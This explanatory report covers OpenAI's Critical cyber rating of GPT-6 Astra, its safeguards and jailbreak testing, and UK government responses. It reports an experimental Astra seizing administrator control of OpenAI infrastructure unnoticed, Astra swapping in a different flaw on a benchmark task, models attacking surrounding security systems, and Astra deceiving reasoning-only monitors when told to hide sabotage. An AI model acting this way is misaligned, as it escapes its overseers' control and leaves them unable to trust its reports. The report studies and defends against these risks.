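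OpenAI needs strong safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because it could do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that an experimental version of Astra gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing, and that staff didn't notice immediately.

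### From GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6.2 Astra

In February 2026 OpenAI took the precaution of treating a model as High for cyber for the first time. The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which specialises in programming. A month later OpenAI extended the same approach to a general-purpose model, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards.

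GPT-5.6 Sol was also rated High, but OpenAI had another reason for releasing it in stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners. The limited preview began on 26 June, and the general release followed in July.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It based this on experts' assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, which showed large gains in coding and cyber skills. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, tightened the protection of the model's weights, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

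OpenAI could still offer vetted customers a specialist model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, because it rated that model High. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of Sol with extra training in tasks such as finding zero-days, and it refuses fewer risky requests. However, The Next Web reports that it did worse than ordinary Sol at discovering vulnerabilities and writing reports on them.

OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the benchmark of known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a reason to discount that score. On one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then assembled 20 V8 vulnerabilities that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On this newer set, Astra took control far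 more often than Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days. OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on a real browser and operating system.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation. Most of the delay came in August, when the company was acting on the possibility that Astra was Critical. By September, it believed its new safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model.

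### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI released Astra to some cybersecurity customers first, then to other paying users, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Enterprise customers get access only if an administrator switches it on (The Next Web, 2026).

The public version does little offensive work. Vetted defenders can get a more permissive one through Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted access programme, which has two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders, whose work includes reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red provides specialist models for authorised vulnerability research and security testing. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced functions and planned to add Daybreak Blue users later.

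The same model behaves very differently at the two levels of access:

| Task | Astra with standard access | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is usable | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Red-teaming, or attacking a system with permission to test it | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

Daybreak Blue users still can't get Astra's help with everything. With their access, it fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate evaluation of advanced cyber work.

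These restrictions limit what users can get from Astra but don't remove the model's skill, so they depend on OpenAI vetting users well and on users not getting around its refusals. Someone who takes over a defender's account would get the defender's version, so OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that it rated High. It gave them the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6, not the stricter ones it had built for Astra. Eight weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra and rated both Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports their results on recent V8 and Chrome vulnerabilities:

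| Model | Attempts that achieved arbitrary code execution |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 50.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 53.5% |

GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra. Within one autumn, OpenAI had extended its Critical rating from its most expensive model to one it sells for everyday work.

OpenAI made default refusals stricter for both 6.2 models, and admits this makes the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cyber tasks. At launch, only a small group approved for Daybreak Red could use GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals. No new threshold prompted these changes, because Critical is already the framework's highest level. Once a model reaches it, any further tightening depends on the company's judgement.

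### What was the evidence for calling Astra Critical?

The best public evidence comes from OpenAI's expert-led tests. The experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, a goal, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents to share the work. The experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

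The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in no more than 12 hours.

Irregular also evaluated Astra for OpenAI, and its findings were more mixed. On FrontierCyber, its benchmark of real products, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34:

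| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. It also found almost no improvement in evading detection, where Sol averaged 51% and Astra 52%. Still, it concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

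Astra's failure on all seven Elite challenges doesn't refute the Critical label, because seven is a small sample. A model able to solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. Irregular also tested Astra without public internet access, whereas OpenAI let it use the web. One of Irregular's browser challenges had the sandbox switched off, so OpenAI's browser test was harder in that respect.

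In November, GPT-6.2 Astra solved none of Irregular's 15 hardest challenges. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving each challenge would fail all 15 only about 0.2% of the time, so this result is harder to attribute to chance than the earlier failures. Some targets seem to be beyond these models, at least under Irregular's conditions.

Whether those failures matter depends on what "hardened" means. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the industry has no firm consensus on what counts as state-of-the-art security. A fully patched browser is hardened by most standards, even if better-protected targets exist.

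The word "many" in OpenAI's definition is a bigger problem, because OpenAI describes full attacks on only one browser and one operating system. Irregular also reports zero-days in phones and databases, including one that let an attacker with network access run commands on a widely used type of database server. These examples cover a good range of products, but outsiders can't judge how well protected each one was. OpenAI withholds the names because the products may still be vulnerable, so few people besides the maintainers can check its claims.

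The published evidence shows that Astra could defeat some hardened systems without expert guidance, and OpenAI had to judge whether these were enough to count as the "many" required for Critical. AISI's later Zero Energy results, in which Astra received only a goal, better match the other criterion for Critical. OpenAI didn't need to be certain in September, because wrongly treating Astra as less than Critical would probably have been much worse than restricting it unnecessarily.

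### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind respond

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. It later sold one model in two versions, Fable for general use and Mythos, with looser safeguards, for approved customers. OpenAI's Daybreak similarly changes how a model behaves for a particular account.

A partner-only release is easier to control because the developer has fewer users to vet and monitor, but most defenders can't use the model. Selling a public version alongside a restricted one reaches more defenders, but the developer must then rely on the public version's safeguards. A capability test of the underlying model applies to both versions, but evaluators must test each version's safeguards separately.

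The first four thresholds in Anthropic's July policy don't cover cyberattacks. Without a formal threshold, a developer can still restrict a model for cyber reasons, but it can also lift the restriction without having to show that anything has changed.

In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the company's alert level for cyber skills and that later versions might reach the full threshold within months. In response, the company sped up its work on mitigations and kept the model available. The alert therefore gives the company time to prepare and doesn't automatically restrict a release.

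### Why safeguards need retesting

A new version of a model can have weaker safeguards than the old one. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's blog review of the system card, quotes OpenAI's admission that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after their resistance to jailbreaks declined.

SecureBio, an outside tester, found a related fault in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test with the separate classifiers switched off, which shows whether the model itself refuses. An early variant rarely refused requests in one of SecureBio's benchmarks. SecureBio told OpenAI on 30 October and received updated variants a week later, and the corrected model refused every request. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the complete product would have missed the fault.

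Because attackers develop new methods, OpenAI checks each model against known jailbreaks and searches for new ones. Before Astra's release, OpenAI's testers found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. Four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious cyber or biological jailbreak. OpenAI's testers had an advantage because they could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. One team's failure to find a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

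Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the gap may be because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attack system it had not used in training.

Even a low failure rate can matter when attackers keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once ($1-0.99^{100}$). For this reason, one of OpenAI's tests counts a defence as successful only if every attempt fails.

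By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so evaluators need to measure how much an attacker gains from a jailbreak. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, Anthropic said it was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard benchmark that rates jailbreaks by their consequences.

OpenAI uses other safeguards against harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. A monitoring system reads Astra's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task if Astra seems to be exceeding its instructions. This monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI tested this ability by asking models to follow arbitrary rules, such as avoiding certain words, while they reasoned. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed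 the rules 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, the model was much better than Sol at deceiving monitors that saw only its reasoning. A specialised monitor that also saw its actions caught nearly every attempt. These tests show that Astra can hide some misbehaviour when told to, but they don't show that it would choose to do so. They are a reason to retest the monitors with each new model, even if no attacker has found a new method.

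Safeguards can also be too strict. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, in which case tasks running through its API would stop (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Each retest should therefore include harmless requests, or a developer could improve its results by making the model refuse almost everything.

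### Can developers judge their own models fairly?

Developers write their own thresholds, run many of the tests, decide whether the safeguards are good enough and can revise the rules later. At OpenAI, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. Developers may earn a great deal from a release, and vague thresholds let them interpret an awkward result favourably. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are frontier AI developers, concedes that words such as "significant" leave the decision to each company's judgement and make companies hard to compare.

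In their defence, developers know their models best and sometimes have to revise the rules. OpenAI retired two tests it had used to identify High models because newer models solved nearly all of them. Outsiders are also involved. SecureBio's finding led to a correction before release, and Irregular published results that don't fully match OpenAI's label. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said Astra had gone through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had requested no changes to its safety measures.

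OpenAI gave its flagship model the most serious label, which is good evidence that it doesn't always interpret results in its favour. But the label may have harmed the company less than it seems, since "Critical" is also a sign to customers that the model is exceptionally capable. Altman's account of the White House review is hard to assess because the government has kept the framework secret.

The company has a more direct stake in deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient, because it can sell the model if it decides they are. It keeps the evidence in an internal report and gives the public a summary.

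Outside testers can also reach a different conclusion about safety than the developer. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. With the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But in AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The two tests covered different situations, so both results can be right. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated the system card to say that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

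More precise thresholds would leave developers less room for interpretation. One of Meta's thresholds describes the automated takeover of a company-sized network that is fully patched and requires more than a password to log in. An outside evaluator could build such a network and test a model on it. A similar test would be harder to design for OpenAI's release standard, which requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

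## How do test results reach the people who defend networks?

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026, the day AISI announced them. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, explained what the results meant for British organisations.

### What the NCSC advised after Zero Energy

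Haigh told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Such an analysis lists what could go wrong and which risks the organisation has accepted. A company might have kept an old server running because few criminals had the skill to break into it. If a model can supply that skill for a few hundred dollars, the company needs to reconsider that decision.

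Help Net Security reports that Haigh advises organisations to start with systems that outsiders can reach over the internet. They should disconnect the ones that don't need to be online and put many of the others behind a login system or a company VPN (a private, encrypted connection). They should patch vulnerabilities within hours. If nobody can scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system, its owner should replace it or take it offline, and until then assume that someone may already have broken in. Haigh also recommends passkeys, tested backups and rehearsals for an attack.

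Independent evidence supports starting with exposed systems. IBM, which sells security services, found that attackers' most common way into a network in 2025 was to exploit an application open to the public. It observed 44% more of these attacks than the year before.

Zero Energy is weaker support for that priority because, with the router fault, the test did not show whether the models could have got in from outside. It provides more evidence about what happens once an attacker is inside, and so about monitoring, isolating infected machines and protecting administrators' accounts.

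Haigh said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, nor was it evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, Infosecurity Magazine reports. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. The two statements are compatible, since many ordinary networks are less secure than Zero Energy. According to *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a summary of the post by the IT firm KBY Technologies, the networks most at risk are those that fall short of the government's existing security standards, and such attacks would probably be detectable. Haigh did not estimate the share of networks at risk, so a company can't use his statement to estimate its own risk.

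### How the advice changed after April

Ministers had already written to businesses about an AISI result. Technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis published their letter on 15 April, about a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, asked for less technical changes than Haigh did:

| | April letter | December post |
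| --- | --- | --- |
| Test behind it | Mythos Preview completed a weakly defended range | Two Astra models completed a hardened range |
| Main requests | Discuss cyber risk at board level, get a Cyber Essentials certificate, join the NCSC's Early Warning service | Reduce internet exposure, patch faster, remove systems that nobody can maintain |
| Deadline | The next board meeting | Hours, for a known vulnerability |

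Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for basic protections against common attacks. Early Warning is a free service that tells organisations about possible attacks on them.

The letter also shows how a finding can lose precision before it reaches defenders. It told businesses that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every four months". AISI had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, and only for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. A reader could also take the letter to mean that models become twice as dangerous every four months, which AISI had not measured. More precise wording would not have changed the practical message.

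In both April and December, officials said that the measures needed against AI are the familiar ones. This makes sense because, according to the letter, most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses such as old software and weak passwords, and removing a weakness stops a person and a model alike. However, the models still got through at Zero Energy, which followed many recommended practices, although it had no security team and the router fault helped them. The familiar measures are therefore probably enough against many cheap, automated attacks, but an organisation facing a model as capable as Astra also needs someone watching the network who can respond quickly.

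Some warnings went through industry regulators. According to Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released*, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, was among those who warned about frontier AI shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Financial firms therefore had about three months' more notice than organisations that waited for the NCSC's post.

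### Using test results to choose defences

A defender with a limited budget has to decide what to do first, and a general warning doesn't help with that. One way to decide is to use Rodriguez and colleagues' method, which estimates how much AI saves an attacker at each stage of an attack. Evaluators match their tests to these stages, and defenders concentrate on the ones where the attacker saves the most.

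Here is an example with invented costs:

| Stage | Cost without AI | Cost with AI | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researching the target | $2,000 | $200 | $1,800 |
| Finding a usable vulnerability | $60,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| Moving through the network | $10,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Avoiding detection | $8,000 | $8,000 | $0 |

The model cuts the cost of research by 90%, a larger percentage than at any other stage, but this barely reduces the total cost. Finding a vulnerability accounts for 85% of the total saving.

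To fill in that row with real figures, evaluators would first estimate what the work costs today, when it may take an expert months. They would then test the model on that stage alone, for example by asking it to find an unreported flaw in real software. The model's cost per success is the price of one vulnerability. If this is far below the expert's price, defenders can try to make vulnerabilities scarcer by searching their own code with a similar model before attackers do. They can also make each vulnerability less useful by taking the affected system off the internet or limiting what an intruder can reach from it.

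In the example, avoiding detection rises from 10% to 29% of the attacker's total cost because everything else has become cheaper. Better detection could therefore be a good investment even though AI has changed nothing at that stage.

Published tests suggest that something similar happened with GPT-6 Astra. Irregular reports that Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, on scenarios that require a whole attack from planning to completion. However, Astra was barely better than Sol at evading detection. This fits Haigh's view that attacks by the newest models would probably be detectable. But Astra still poses a risk, because it evaded detection in about half of Irregular's tests, and detection helps only if someone acts on it. The next model may also be better at evading detection, so testers need to repeat the comparison with each release.

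Attackers can also adapt to the defences. If software vulnerabilities become hard to exploit again, some attackers will go back to stolen passwords. Rodriguez and colleagues partly allow for this by examining a set of different attacks, but the set would need updating as attackers change their methods.

### Alternating attack and defence

Models can also do some of the defensive work. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on using models to harden systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. To harden a system, a model could scan for misconfigurations and work out how an attacker might combine them. An automated response could block suspicious traffic or quarantine a process.

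The NCSC has since proposed a "Cyber Shield" in which "red" agents look for weaknesses and "blue" agents defend against threats in real time, according to Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*. If the two take turns, the red agent can also test each repair the blue agent makes, in case it was incomplete or opened a new way in.

Zero Energy went through part of this cycle by accident, when the models exploited the router fault that AISI now plans to correct.

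A simple calculation shows both the promise of taking turns and its main limitation. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, of which the red agent is able to find 80. In each round it finds 40% of those that remain, and the blue agent repairs them correctly. After five rounds the number of flaws left is

$$20+80\cdot 0.6^5\approx 26.$$

The red agent could still find only six of these 26 flaws. Its attacks now mostly fail, so the system looks nearly secure, but anyone with a stronger model could exploit the other 20. Defenders would need to start again whenever a more capable model appeared, and continuous capability testing could help them know when to do so.

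Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout told Professional Security that the wrong defensive action can disrupt hospitals, industrial plants and public services as much as the attack itself. A blue (defensive) agent that suggests changes to test software is fairly safe, but one that can disconnect machines in a hospital needs strict limits.

### What has early access achieved?

Defenders who get a model before attackers do should be able to fix flaws first. The largest attempt at this is Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. At the launch, Anthropic claimed the model had found thousands of zero-days, some of them decades old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

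That claim is about the number of flaws found, and finding a flaw is only the first step. Somebody must then confirm it, the software's maker must write a fix, and every organisation that uses the software must install it. In a hypothetical case where makers fixed 80% of the flaws and users installed 70% of those fixes in time, 44% of the opportunities for attack would remain. Glasswing's success therefore depends on how many fixes users installed.

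The British government has published more about the repairs in its own, much smaller trial. Teams from nine government organisations met every week for a month to scan departments' public code with frontier models. The government says they reported 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could have let attackers skip a login, expose data or run their own commands. The teams fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

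The most detailed example involves a key government digital service. One of its GitHub repositories had an automated workflow that started when someone commented on a proposed code change. GitHub's protections against proposed changes from strangers did not apply, because a comment triggered the workflow. The workflow copied text from the comment into its settings, and a later step executed that text as code. An outsider could therefore have run commands by posting a carefully written comment, then perhaps stolen the workflow's access tokens and used them to approve malicious changes.

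One team used a chain of six AI agents, each of which challenged the previous agent's conclusions, and a person checked the results. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after it found a backup mechanism. Another team ran conventional scanners first and gave their output to a model as leads. The model read the source code, looked for ways to combine individual flaws into an attack, and then checked whether each finding was viable.

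The tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding. But some findings were already known and under control, and the figure excludes staff time. If checking each finding took an hour at £50, that would have added another £20,000 before any repairs.

In The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*, Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC had already named this problem as the most underrated AI cyber threat. He predicted that models will reveal how vulnerable organisations are, and that organisations won't have the capacity to sort through the findings and respond. He expects those that can use AI for defence to end up better off, after a painful period for those that can't. The trial supports his concern, since agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them.

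The government started with its public code, which was relatively easy because the code had already passed a review before publication and the teams could share it with AI companies with little further checking. The next phase will include private code, which may contain more secrets and need more careful handling. The case study doesn't report how long each repair took, so it can't show whether the teams would have fixed the flaws before an attacker with the same model could exploit them.

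According to the government, the trial showed that many models at or near the frontier find flaws in code about equally well when the process is well designed. Defenders without special access can therefore start with a model already on sale. Attackers can do the same, so keeping the best model from them may protect less than the gap in test scores suggests, at least for finding flaws in code.

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury, working with the NSA and CISA, to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. According to IBM, the clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the discovery, validation and repair of software vulnerabilities. It could stop several companies from separately reporting the same flaw to one volunteer maintainer, and could decide which repairs are most urgent. But it would also hold a list of unrepaired flaws, which would make it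 a target for attackers.

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, so the clearinghouse was due by early July. The government has refused to release the terms on which companies take part, so a small software maker can't read them before deciding whether to join.

### How long do defenders have?

If AISI's measured lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model with cyber skills like GPT-6 Astra's will appear between 3 January and 3 April 2027, and one with skills like GPT-6.2 Astra's will appear between mid-March and mid-June.

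The time left to prepare depends on which warning a defender acted on:

| Warning | Months until 3 January 2027 | Months until 3 April 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August: OpenAI can't rule out that Astra is Critical | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| 1 September: OpenAI rates Astra Critical | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| 1 December: AISI and the NCSC publish | 1.1 | 4.0 |

An organisation that waited for official advice may have had only five weeks. The August warning was earlier but harder to act on, because it came from the company that was about to sell the model and included no independent test.

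The NCSC's broader forecast, some time in 2027, allows for AISI's caution that the lag may not hold after the recent jumps. Defenders should still plan for the early dates, because the risk of facing Astra's skills with their old systems still online is worse than spending some money earlier than necessary. Attackers are already using less capable models against them through ARTEX, so the danger predates January.

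Five weeks is long enough to disconnect unnecessary systems and turn on stronger logins, but not to replace a hospital's old equipment, which may need a new budget, a supplier and months of testing. Taking such systems offline may be the only part of the NCSC's advice that anyone can follow in time, and a hospital may be unable to do even that.

Patching has a second, much shorter deadline, which recurs with every new flaw. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) warns that AI speeds up this work, leaving organisations less time to patch, and advises them to assume that attackers will get in.

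The number of known but unpatched flaws at any moment is roughly

$$N=r\,T,$$

where $r$ is the number of relevant fixes published each week and $T$ is the average number of weeks an organisation takes to install one. With 20 fixes a week and a 30-day delay, about 86 flaws are open at any time. With a 12-hour delay there are one or two. If AI tripled the number of flaws that researchers find and makers fix, an organisation would have to cut its delay from 30 days to 10 just to stay at 86. Early-access programmes therefore create work for everyone who uses the software, even when they succeed.

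Patching within hours leaves an organisation less time to check that an update won't break something. It also depends on suppliers, since a customer can't patch a zero-day until the software's maker releases a fix. For this reason NCSC New Zealand also recommends reducing exposure, monitoring for unusual behaviour and finding out which suppliers' software an organisation relies on.

### Do warnings lead to action?

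In the British government's trial, departments repaired all the critical flaws they found, but the government's broader plans have moved more slowly. In an April letter, Kendall and Jarvis told businesses that the government would publish a National Cyber Action Plan "shortly". At the start of December it was still due the following week, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The letter also mentioned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill had not yet become law.

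During those seven and a half months, the time horizon of the best models would have grown about threefold at AISI's 4.7-month doubling time.

Kelly's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* (2026) reports that in November a House of Lords committee criticised the government's preparations, and MPs warned that the country was unprepared for future threats. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) also faults organisations, blaming "tech on the cheap" for longstanding weaknesses that AI can find and exploit. If so, many organisations have neglected basic security for years, and another announcement about a capable model may not change that without money or a legal duty.

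The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IT Pro. Some of the increase could come from victims being more likely to look for signs of AI and report them since the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The figure also can't show whether organisations that followed the NCSC's advice suffered fewer successful attacks.

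Measuring the effect of warnings on defenders would require data on what defenders did. KBY Technologies expects company boards to start asking how long their staff take to install a supplier's patch on internet-facing systems. If the NCSC collected this figure from the same organisations before and after each warning, it could find out which warnings made them patch faster.
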